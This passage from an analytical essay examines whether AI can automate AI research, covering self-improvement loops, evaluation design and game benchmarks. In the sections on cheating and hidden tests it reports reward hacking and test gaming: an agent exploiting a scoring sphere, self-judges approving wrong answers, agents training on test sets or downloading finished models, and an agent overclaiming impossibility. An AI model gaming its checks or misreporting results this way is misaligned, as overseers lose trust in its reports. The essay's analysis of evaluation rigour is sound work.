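Two ratings a year apart are too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Pass marks make this harder because they hide partial progress. If models go from writing terrible papers to nearly acceptable ones, reviewers will reject all of them, and the first acceptance will look like a sudden leap. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes two months spent building benchmarks to detect that kind of partial progress. The shadow evaluations contain a little evidence of such progress. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning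 wrote papers so poor that the team did not send them to the original authors. With reasoning turned on, the literature reviews and the writing improved.

### Why mathematics went differently

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. More AI proofs have followed, including some from Google.

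Systems capable of this very likely have some creativity. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a routine application of known methods was unlikely to work. The result contrasts sharply with two rejected conference papers, although Claude does not deserve all the credit, because Alpöge contributed to the proof, and the model was newer than the ones in the shadow evaluations.

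This is partly because a conjecture comes with an exact statement of what would count as an answer, whereas the Personas agent had to decide for itself which traits to study and what would show that it could control them. A proof checker also rejects any proof with a gap. When the TabPFN agent's methods failed, it wrote a paper claiming that no method could succeed. Lean would have rejected that reasoning, because a handful of failures does not prove that something is impossible.

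Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads anywhere useful. Someone who has proved a hundred lemmas may be no closer to the theorem, and has to decide whether to continue or try another route. AI that can find long proofs must therefore have some ability to choose promising directions, at least in mathematics.

### Judgement, feedback or training

The agents in the shadow evaluations got feedback, but they could answer a reviewer's complaint with a caveat and move on, whereas a Lean error stays until someone fixes it. The AI reviews also listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones. A good researcher would have recognised which objection ruined the paper, but the agents treated all the objections as about equally important.

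This looks like a failure of judgement, but the study's co-authors disagree about how to describe it. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty logic or "epistemic lock-in", an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The graders found the initial ideas reasonable and interesting, which is evidence against a lack of creativity, at least at the start of a project. The agents could also have started again at any time by giving the question to a subagent with no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did, even though they used subagents constantly. Their main weakness seems to have been deciding whether to persist with an idea or start over.

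Training could explain why models have that weakness despite being so strong at engineering. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. A model can repeatedly practise repairing broken programs, but it gets far less practice at working on a research question for a week and then finding out whether the time was well spent.

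If that is right, companies could train research judgement once they had a reliable automatic grader. The AI reviewers are an obvious candidate, because they consistently rejected the agents' bad papers. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. To find out whether the reviewers can recognise quality, someone would have to give them good papers too. METR's philosophy task gives reason to doubt that they can, since models were worse than people at judging arguments.

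A model trained with an imperfect grader may also learn to produce whatever the grader scores well. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted, and as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. It is also what one would expect if a company trained a model to satisfy AI reviewers with poor taste.

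AI could greatly speed up AI research before anyone solves this problem, because people can choose the questions and leave much of the remaining work to AI. Agents at OpenAI already complete many research tasks of a few hours by themselves. In METR's NanoGPT test, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle, although many were not very original, according to The Decoder.

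By Amdahl's law, the time people spend on research choices would limit how much AI could speed up research, but the speed-up could still be large. AI's poor research judgement is therefore a much stronger reason to expect full automation to come late than to expect AI progress to stay slow.

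## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

In a self-improvement experiment, an agent proposes a change to an AI system, runs the changed version and tests it. If the new version scores well enough, it becomes the starting point for the next change, whereas in most of the tests described so far, the agent starts every task from the same place. The cycle can repeat a hundred times with nobody intervening.

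Experiments differ in what they let the agent change. Changing the harness takes the least computing power because it needs no training run. An agent can also change the training data or the training method, and so the model's weights, but that takes far more. People still choose the goal, the tests, the budget and the rule for which versions to keep. In many experiments they also choose the agent that proposes the changes and never replace it, so the improved system does not improve anything itself.

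### Agents that rewrite agents

A Gödel Machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only once it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the system described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) relies on testing instead. A coding agent edits its own code to produce new agents. An archive keeps earlier versions, and the next edit can start from one of these instead of the current best. People wrote the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing which version to edit next, and the agent cannot change those rules.

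The experiment uses skill at coding as a proxy for skill at self-improvement, since improving an agent's code is a coding task. But the two skills can differ. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of 114 self-improvement studies, cites one in which an agent's benchmark score diverged from the performance of its descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that the original Darwin Gödel Machine's improver achieved almost nothing over 50 steps in a new field, even after self-improvement in another.

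In the Hyperagents system, the agent can also edit the part of itself that proposes changes, and what it learned in one field helped in another. But Chen and colleagues point out that the transfer to the new field included the part that performs tasks as well as the part that proposes changes. The system may have done better there because it started out better at performing tasks.

Weco AI, a company with a commercial research agent, built AIDE² to improve agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the research agent's code and past grades, then rewrites the code. The new version replaces the old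 one only if it earns a higher grade on private data that the research agent never sees.

The outer agent ran unattended for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites. The loop accepted seven of them, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749.

Test scores are noisy, so a loop that keeps every new record will sometimes accept a rewrite that is no better than the last version. Chen and colleagues calculate that 99 worthless proposals would set an average of 4.2 records if the errors in their scores were independent. On the same assumption, about one run in nine would set seven or more. Weco's two other runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Part of the rise may also come from a fairer test, because the final version includes a repair to a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever a single one failed.

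The results on other benchmarks are much better evidence. Weco tested the final version on four benchmarks that were not used to select it, and it matched or beat the commercial agent on all four. One of them, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. The improved agents found nearly the same large gain in all three attempts, while the original and the commercial agent each came close in at most one. However, an earlier version, from step 47, beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

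Most of the changes the loop found were sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt, so it could use its whole budget refining one idea. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also puts a short summary in each prompt instead of the full history, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments.

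Weco's commercial agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 rewrites of the research agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The seven improved versions wrote none of them, so the agent making the improvements did not itself improve during those eight days.

### Agents that train models

Training a model is closer to what an AI company does, and mistakes cost much more. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that spent several weeks post-training a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same code, which people had checked. One agent reran the baseline to measure noise, and the others each explored a different kind of change. A "meta agent" then rewrote the research plan for the next round.

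| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000. In round 3 the agents greatly improved their score on the internal test, largely by training on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score barely changed. The meta agent then asked for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score.

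Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system stopped relying on its own measure. The decision was good, but people had already done part of the thinking by writing into the meta agent's fixed instructions that the leaderboard was authoritative and that any gap between the two scores was a signal to watch. Because the system read the leaderboard after every round, 0.86 is not a true held-out score either. The gains fell from 0.02 a round to 0.01, but this is weak evidence about the loop because the scores are rounded and close to the best human result.

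*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten AI models could train the same 30-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. Each had up to 144 hours, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own reasoning. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. All ten produced a working assistant.

Huang and colleagues tested these assistants on 20 benchmarks. On the 12 where NVIDIA's own post-trained version was clearly better than the base model, they measured how much of that gap each agent had closed. GPT-6 Astra closed a median of 76%, and the weakest agent closed 32%. NVIDIA's version answered with its reasoning mode off, which made it easier to match.

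People also compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model had written them. The rank correlation between the benchmark results and the votes was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. With only ten models, anything below about 0.65 could be chance. Competition mathematics scores were almost unrelated to the votes. Muse Spark 1.3's assistant had the best score on a 2026 mathematics contest but came eighth with voters, partly because it sometimes used up its whole answer limit on reasoning.

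Using more compute did not reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 of its 1,000 GPU-hours and stopped after 12 hours, when its model got 59 of 60 questions right on a test Gemini had written. People still preferred that model to two models whose agents had used nearly all their GPU-hours. Poor decisions about when to stop also hurt the agents in the shadow evaluations of open-ended research.

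In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's version in human ratings, after an adjustment for length and formatting. On benchmarks, the median gain was only two points of the gap, and agents that gained more with voters did not tend to gain more on benchmarks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's assistant improved most with voters, as its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. No agent got the extra days without the votes, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from more training.

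Neither experiment used an improved AI system to make further improvements. The agents in RSI Arena trained a model smaller than themselves, and that model never did any research. Amazon's system used the same agents throughout.

### Cheating and hidden tests

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring changes will also keep those that score highest by cheating. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics experiment that accepted a change only after it passed several tests, including a held-out task. The robot never completed its real task in 123 rounds. The scoring program drew a sphere around the target, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

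AI judges can fail in the same way. In another study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's own judge approved 72% of the model's answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same wrong answers, so switching judges would not have solved the problem.

Hiding the test from the agent helps, but the loop can still fit its versions to a hidden test if it uses the scores to decide which ones survive. A sound experiment therefore needs three sets of tests: one whose scores the agent sees, a private one for choosing which versions to keep, and one that nobody uses until the end. AIDE² had all three. Among the 90 studies in the review that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 60% tested on tasks that had not been used to choose versions. A more careful human check of a random sample put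 the figure at 45%.

The size of a measured improvement can depend heavily on the test. A coding system called the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it used for self-improvement, but gained only 10 and 13 points on two held-out tests. Those gains are still a real improvement, but the first result alone would greatly overstate it.

Self-improvement does not always increase cheating. Weco asked its agents to write fast GPU kernels, then checked whether the kernels still gave a speed-up inside a real training program. The original agent's work failed this check in 55% of 38 cases and the final version's in 32%, although the loop had never selected for honesty. One possible reason is that the final version includes a reminder in every coding prompt that the score will be based on private data, but Srikanth and colleagues did not establish the cause. The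 commercial agent failed in 39% of cases, which is only three more cases than the final version.

RSI Arena's organisers tried to remove the temptation to train on test sets by not telling the agents which benchmarks the evaluation would use. Two agents found benchmark questions in their training data and deleted them without being asked, and the organisers found no training on test sets. On PostTrainBench, where agents are given a single named benchmark to target in each run, some agents trained on the test set and others downloaded a finished model instead of training their own.

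### Whether gains carry over to new tasks

A held-out test can still closely resemble the tasks a system practised on, so *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures gains on tasks increasingly different from the practice tasks. It uses six games and three methods of self-improvement, all of which keep the underlying model fixed. One method adds to a written playbook of strategies, another rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and harness, and the third is based on Hyperagents.

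| Test after self-improvement | Cases that improved |
|---|---|
| The same tasks again | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks from the same game, equally hard | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks from the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs the same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different main skill (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

Practice nearly always helped with new tasks of the same kind. With a different game, it was about as likely to have no effect or do harm as to help. All three methods got better at a game called Sweepmine after practising on one called Hero, but worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine. Two of the games had only five fixed test tasks each, so some of these results could be noise.

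Xu and colleagues also found a reason the gains did not build on one another. They classified the 915 changes that the three methods had kept by the end. Most applied to a single game, and none altered the procedure for making improvements, even though the Hyperagents method was allowed to rewrite everything.

### Testing the improver

To test whether self-improvement has produced a better improver, researchers can give the original and the improved system identical copies of a third AI system and the same budget for improving it. They then score both results on tests that neither improver has seen. They repeat the comparison to average out luck, and run it again with improvers from later rounds. Chen and colleagues call this a "swap test". It applies the idea of effective recursion that Duan and colleagues proposed.

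Scores from an ordinary run cannot replace this test, because the improver and the system it works on change together. Gains may shrink even as the improver gets better, because the system has less left to improve. They may also grow when the improver hasn't changed, if it reaches a version of the system that happens to be easy to improve.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show how many points each improver adds to the score of the same third system on a held-out test. Every improver starts with a fresh copy of that system and has the same budget.

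| Improver | Shrinking gains | Steady gains | Growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one round of self-improvement | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After two rounds | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| After three rounds | 7.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

In the first column, each round raises the number of points the improver adds by half as much as the round before, so it will never add more than 8 points. In the second, each improver adds 2 points more than the one before. In the third, each adds one and a half times as much as the one before, the pattern Good's argument requires. Whether real growth of this kind would run away also depends on how quickly research gets harder, which is a question for economic models. If every improver added 4 points, the loop would have produced better systems but not a better improver.

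The first two rows are identical in all three columns. A single comparison can therefore show that an improver has got better, but it takes at least one more generation to show whether the gains are compounding.

### What the comparisons have found

Few studies run this test. Of the 26 in the review that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four start both improvers from identical systems on equal budgets. Three experiments show how much the results vary:

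| Experiment | Original or human-built improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRSI | +4.9 points | +7.2 points |
| SpecRSI | +5.7 points | +6.9 points |
| AIDE² | Final grade 0.782 | Final grade 0.780 |

MetaRSI comes closest to passing the full test. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes separate procedures for improving a system's data, harness and model, and a meta agent that revises how the system schedules them. Chen and colleagues report that its developers took two copies of one system and improved one with the original schedule and the other with the revised schedule, using equal budgets and sealed test data. The revised schedule produced a gain nearly 50% larger than the original's. The experiment fits all three columns of the invented example, but it covers only one step from one starting system.

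SpecRSI, described in *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), ran for longer. Its improver learns from completed searches which edits to try and which checks to run. In a comparison from the same starting point, the updated improver did better in all five repetitions. However, these gains were measured on the scores that the search was trying to raise, so gains on held-out tests might be smaller.

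In another test, each improver ran for 20 rounds, continuing from its own previous result. From the second round on, an improver that kept learning gained a total of 42.1 points, while a fixed one gained 21.2. This is good evidence that updating the improver helps over a long run, but not that progress accelerates. The learning improver averaged only 2.2 points a round, well below the 6.9 it gained in the same-start test, so the gains per round probably shrank. That could be because the improver stopped getting better or because there was less left to improve.

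In the hardest test of AIDE², Weco put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the commercial agent that had written all the earlier rewrites. Both started from the same research agent and had three runs of 50 steps. The improved agent approached its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the commercial agent, but their final scores were almost equal. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that doing enough runs to settle it would be too expensive.

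A tie with two years of human engineering is respectable, but Weco did not run the original, stripped-down research agent as an improver. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether 47 steps of self-improvement made the agent better at improving other agents. The scores also come from the benchmark that the loop used for selection, not from held-out tests.

Other experiments compare runs in which the improver can change with runs in which it is frozen. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports that freezing it lowered the final success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. In a side experiment on one game, SelfImprove-Bench explicitly allowed the system to edit its improver. The system's score rose from 0.751 to 1.326, but it reached 1.207 with the improver frozen, so about four-fifths of the gain did not need a better improver. These comparisons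 do not start each generation from the same system, but they suggest that most of the progress in current experiments comes from repeated search.

Even the small advantages deserve some doubt. The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons that Chen and colleagues found. That record is suspiciously good, given that 73% of studies ran their loop only once or did not report the number of runs, and that developers mostly test their own systems.

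In one of the four properly matched comparisons, from a system called MASS, a new generation of the model replaced its predecessor as the improver. This is closer to what would happen if each new Claude or GPT helped build the next. AI judges rated the new generation higher, but the system's results stayed about the same on two benchmarks that a computer could check.

STOP, a system from 2024, comes closest to a test over several rounds. Its developers measured the improver from every round on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same solutions. The improvers worked on code for those tasks rather than on whole AI systems, so the experiment was much smaller than MetaRSI's. Self-improvement produced a better improver with GPT-4 as the underlying model, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A negative result from an old model is therefore weak evidence about stronger, current ones.

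## Game-playing as a test of generality

In SelfImprove-Bench, agents that practised one game got better at a different one only about half the time. AI models in general may improve just as unevenly, mostly on the coding and research tasks that companies train them on. If so, AI could speed up AI R&D a great deal without getting much better at anything else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence, although much of the AI industry assumes that superintelligence would soon follow.

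Games are a convenient way to check how general AI progress is. Designers can invent games that no model has trained on, and people can play the same games for comparison.

But a system could automate AI R&D and still be bad at games. *Sparks of RSI* argues that the most likely route to recursive self-improvement is the automation of routine AI R&D, which includes setting up reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. According to the post, such training is the only current method that gives language models a wide variety of deep skills. An AI that played chess badly could therefore build a chess training environment and produce a successor that played well. Generality would then result from recursive self-improvement, and a test of generality would miss the start of that process.

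This is a good reason not to use games to date the start of RSI. It is a weaker reason to expect the loop to spread to everything else, because many skills lack the exact rules and clear winner that chess has. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, current models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. New games help show whether models are overcoming that limit.

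### What an unfamiliar game demands

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) describes 70 new games made of short strings of text. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In one game, the player learns on the second level that using an "n" it is carrying builds a bridge. On the third level, the bridge is too short to cross a barrier three characters wide. The player experiments in a sandbox and discovers that standing on a "~" triples the bridge's length. By then it can no longer win the level, so it lets its remaining steps run out, starts again, carries the "~" to the barrier and crosses.

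The player has to explore without knowing what it is looking for, remember a rule from an earlier level, and plan several moves ahead. In games with graphics, it also has to read the screen.

The simplest comparison with people is whether the AI wins, but a program can sometimes win by trying every possible move. ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts actions. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

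with a small bonus for beating the human number. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count. Later levels carry more weight because they combine what the player learned earlier. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth is worth 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people therefore gets 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions, it gets 10%.

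The human number is roughly the median among people who completed the level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's result, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the lowest possible number of actions unattainable, however well someone played afterwards.

A score of 100% is well above what an average person gets, because the baseline leaves out people who failed and the formula sharply lowers slow players' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

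### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar objects, so knowledge of the world is little help. The designers had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two finished it. Twenty-five games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden ones to test companies' models and another 55 for a competition.

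When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. In a set of 55 five-level games, a model could get that score by completing the first level of four games as efficiently as a person and completing no other levels.

The scores in the table come from the launch paper, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness, which is the same for every company, shows a model its past moves and notes but discards its private reasoning after each move. The provider's harness uses the company's own memory features, which keep that reasoning and summarise long histories.

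| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

This was faster than the designers expected. They had thought people would stay more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that models tend either to misunderstand a game or to work out its rules and then play it about as efficiently as people. Astra was much more expensive than people, though. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they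 attempted, before bonuses.

The harness made a large difference. OpenAI had noticed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had no access to its earlier reasoning, so it had to work out the game again at every move. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its text output to a sixth. Differences in harness may also explain part of Opus 5's lead in July, because Anthropic's interface apparently already had features that the older OpenAI interface lacked.

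François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts such settings if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That seems fair, since human players also remember their recent thoughts. However, the standard column is a safer measure of progress, because an increase from 0.5% to 81.2% with no special memory features must come mostly from better models.

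A model can score higher without being more general, because a company could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the hidden games different from the public ones so that memorising the public games would not be enough. Training on a wide enough variety of invented games might still help.

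A model that does well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can still do badly on the newer ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Seventy games that no company had seen

DiG-bench is a good check on whether the improvement was real because it came out in August 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 5, so Anthropic had little chance to train the model for these games. Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released early in the year, won 18. On ARC-AGI-3, the same two models scored 30.2% and 0.4%. Two teams designed these tests separately, one with coloured grids and the other with text, and both found a large gain. This is some of the best evidence that models have become better at learning unfamiliar rules in general.

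Most of the difficulty is in finding the rules. When Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules, without advice on strategy, it won 69 games instead of 18. They also turned five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini beat all five in about as many steps as people needed. This suggests that difficulty reading the grid contributed a lot to its near-zero score on ARC-AGI-3.

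Every model lost more than half of the 20 games in the top two of seven difficulty tiers, and taking the best model's result for each game gave only 9 wins. Prime Agent, a product that runs Opus 5 in a better harness, had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but on these 20 it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness. Either Prime Agent suits ARC-AGI-3 in particular, or it mainly helps with seeing and remembering, which are easy in short text games. Most models played each game only once, so small differences between their scores mean little.

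In *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) guesses that AI will match people on DiG-bench by mid-2027, and expects recursive self-improvement to "seriously kick off" at that point. He reasons that creativity requires discovering undocumented facts about a new situation.

The connection is plausible but loose. Discovering hidden rules is part of research, but in DiG-bench someone has already chosen a problem that has a solution. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at deciding what was worth testing and for how long. METR's report suggests that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, months before Clark's date. Matching people at these games is therefore evidently not necessary for a large speed-up.

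It is also unclear what it would mean for an AI to match people on these games. For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on a first attempt, but that does not mean anyone won them all. The players were mostly puzzle enthusiasts, and some spent over an hour on a game. An AI that won every game would be far better than a typical person. Battleday and colleagues give no average human score.

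### Pokémon and the help that models get

Claude, Gemini and GPT models have all finished Pokémon games, in which a player explores a large world, trains creatures and fights battles. Gemini beat *Pokémon Blue* in 2025, which *On getting unstuck* credits to good scaffolding (the tools in its harness). Claude took more than a year and several new models to beat *Pokémon Red*. According to the same post, Claude gradually got better at remembering, understanding space and avoiding tunnel vision, until it was just good enough to finish.

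Claude Fable 5's run through *Pokémon FireRed* in June 2026 is the clearest example of how much the harness can matter. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game even with a complex harness that gave them extra help. Fable 5 beat it using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game, according to *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*, a time-lapse video of the run.

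Fable 5 did have help from prior knowledge of the game. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, a blogger repeated the run and read the model's reasoning. The game begins with an errand to collect a parcel, and 141 turns before receiving it, Fable 5 wrote down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. Later it recognised an opponent from memory and tried to recall his team. It had evidently learned from some of the many online guides to *FireRed*. In a follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger attributes about half of Fable 5's fluency to memorised walkthroughs. That is a rough personal judgement, but even a much smaller share would make the run poor evidence that Fable 5 can learn a new game.

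GPT-5.6 Sol also beat *FireRed* from vision alone, yet it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It also won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a more interesting result because the card game came out after the model's training data ended. The model could not have memorised the sequel, though its training data may have covered the first *Slay the Spire* well.

Comparing Pokémon runs over time is difficult because the harness keeps changing. One change during Claude's long attempt let it escape random battles in fewer steps, which left more of its limited memory for the difficult cave near the end. It is unclear how well earlier models would have done with that change. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* acknowledges that Pokémon is too long and expensive to be a rigorous benchmark.

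### NetHack, Factorio and matches between models

Other games test skills that short puzzles leave out. *NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987, generates a new dungeon every time, so a model can know the rules from online guides but cannot memorise a route. The game also ends permanently when the player dies. *NetHack* is the hardest part of BALROG, a suite of six existing game environments. In BALROG's first results, from late 2024, every model got less than 2% of the way through *NetHack*.

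In the Factorio Learning Environment (2025), a model builds factories in the game *Factorio* by writing Python code. Early models worked out how to use electric mining drills but could not automate electronic circuit production, which takes many connected steps. Because the model plays by programming, progress might reflect better coding as much as better planning.

Google's Kaggle Game Arena has AI models play games against one another. OpenAI's o3 won the arena's first chess tournament in August 2025, beating Grok 4 in the final. This kind of test never saturates, since better models also face better opponents. But a model's rank shows only how it compares with other models, and a company that wants a higher rank can train its model on millions of recorded chess games.

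These early results come from models that are one to two years old, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Playing, programming and practising

A system can win a game by choosing each move itself, by writing a program that plays, or by training on the game beforehand. Choosing each move is the closest match to what the human testers did. GPT-6 Astra did this in the standard harness, and it invented a compact shorthand for its notes on where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

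In a different harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked the predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize does not treat this as a fair comparison with people. It may be the more relevant result for AI R&D, because research agents can also write code. *Schema* (2026) describes another agent that works this way, expressing the rules of an unknown game as a program.

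Interpreting a game score requires knowing who did the programming. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. Its designers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit some games.

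Tufa Labs, a competitor in ARC Prize's contest, took a similar approach with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. As ARC Prize (2026) reported, this won a mid-year prize, and Tufa Labs later won the final with 72.6%. General-purpose small models score far lower without such preparation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, got 5.8% in October, although on a different set of hidden games. Much of Tufa's score therefore probably reflects what its designers knew about ARC-AGI-3 rather than how general its model is.

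Training on a game can work even with a tiny model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a small neural network that learned by trial and error led an early preview of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 12.58%. That was far above what the best language models scored at the full launch. Karten (2026) reports training a model with 8 billion parameters to play games from vision alone before Fable 5's *FireRed* run. Neither result suggests that the model could learn an unrelated game. ARC Prize made the same point when it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying a person's moves.

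### Which results would count as broad gains

A win is good evidence of generality when the game is new, the harness was not built for it, and the model could not have trained on anything similar. By that standard, some obscure results would be much stronger evidence than some of the best-known ones.

| Game | Result that would suggest broad gains | Result that could come from targeted training |
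|---|---|---|
| DiG-bench | A model in a basic harness wins most of the hardest private games | Scores rise on the 21 public games but not on the 49 private ones |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Models that improve on it also improve on DiG-bench | Another score near 100% |
| Pokémon | A model finishes a new fan-made game as easily as *FireRed* | A faster run through *FireRed* |
| NetHack | A general-purpose model survives deep into many random dungeons | A model trained on NetHack wins but is no better at other games |
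| Factorio | A model plans large factories in a modified game with new recipes | A model builds the standard factories from memory |
| Chess in Game Arena | A model also plays well after a change to the rules | A higher chess ranking |

GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 would be much more informative alongside a DiG-bench score. Battleday and colleagues finished collecting their DiG-bench results on 11 August, three weeks before Astra came out. If Astra's gains are broad, it should win many of the private games that defeated Opus 5. Fable 5's *FireRed* run needs a similar comparison. *The Brave Wanderer* provides a suitable one by using the same model and harness on a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026. The game shares Pokémon's basic rules, but the model cannot rely on a memorized map.

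ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The first scores will probably be low, but this won't show that the gains on ARC-AGI-3 were narrow, because designers choose tasks that current models fail. A rapid rise afterwards will also be hard to interpret, since companies will have seen the public examples. The most useful scores will come from models that were finished before the test appeared and that its designers did not use to choose the tasks.

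None of these results would show that AI had caused its own improvement. A test closer to *Sparks of RSI* would start with a new game that a model plays badly. The model would get a fixed amount of compute to build practice tasks and train a successor without human help, and the successor would then play hidden levels of the game. If the successor won, the AI would have extended its own abilities to something its developers had not trained it for. The test could then be repeated with other unfamiliar games, with each successor training the next on the same amount of compute, to see whether the AI was also getting better at extending its abilities.

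## 3D modelling as a test of generality

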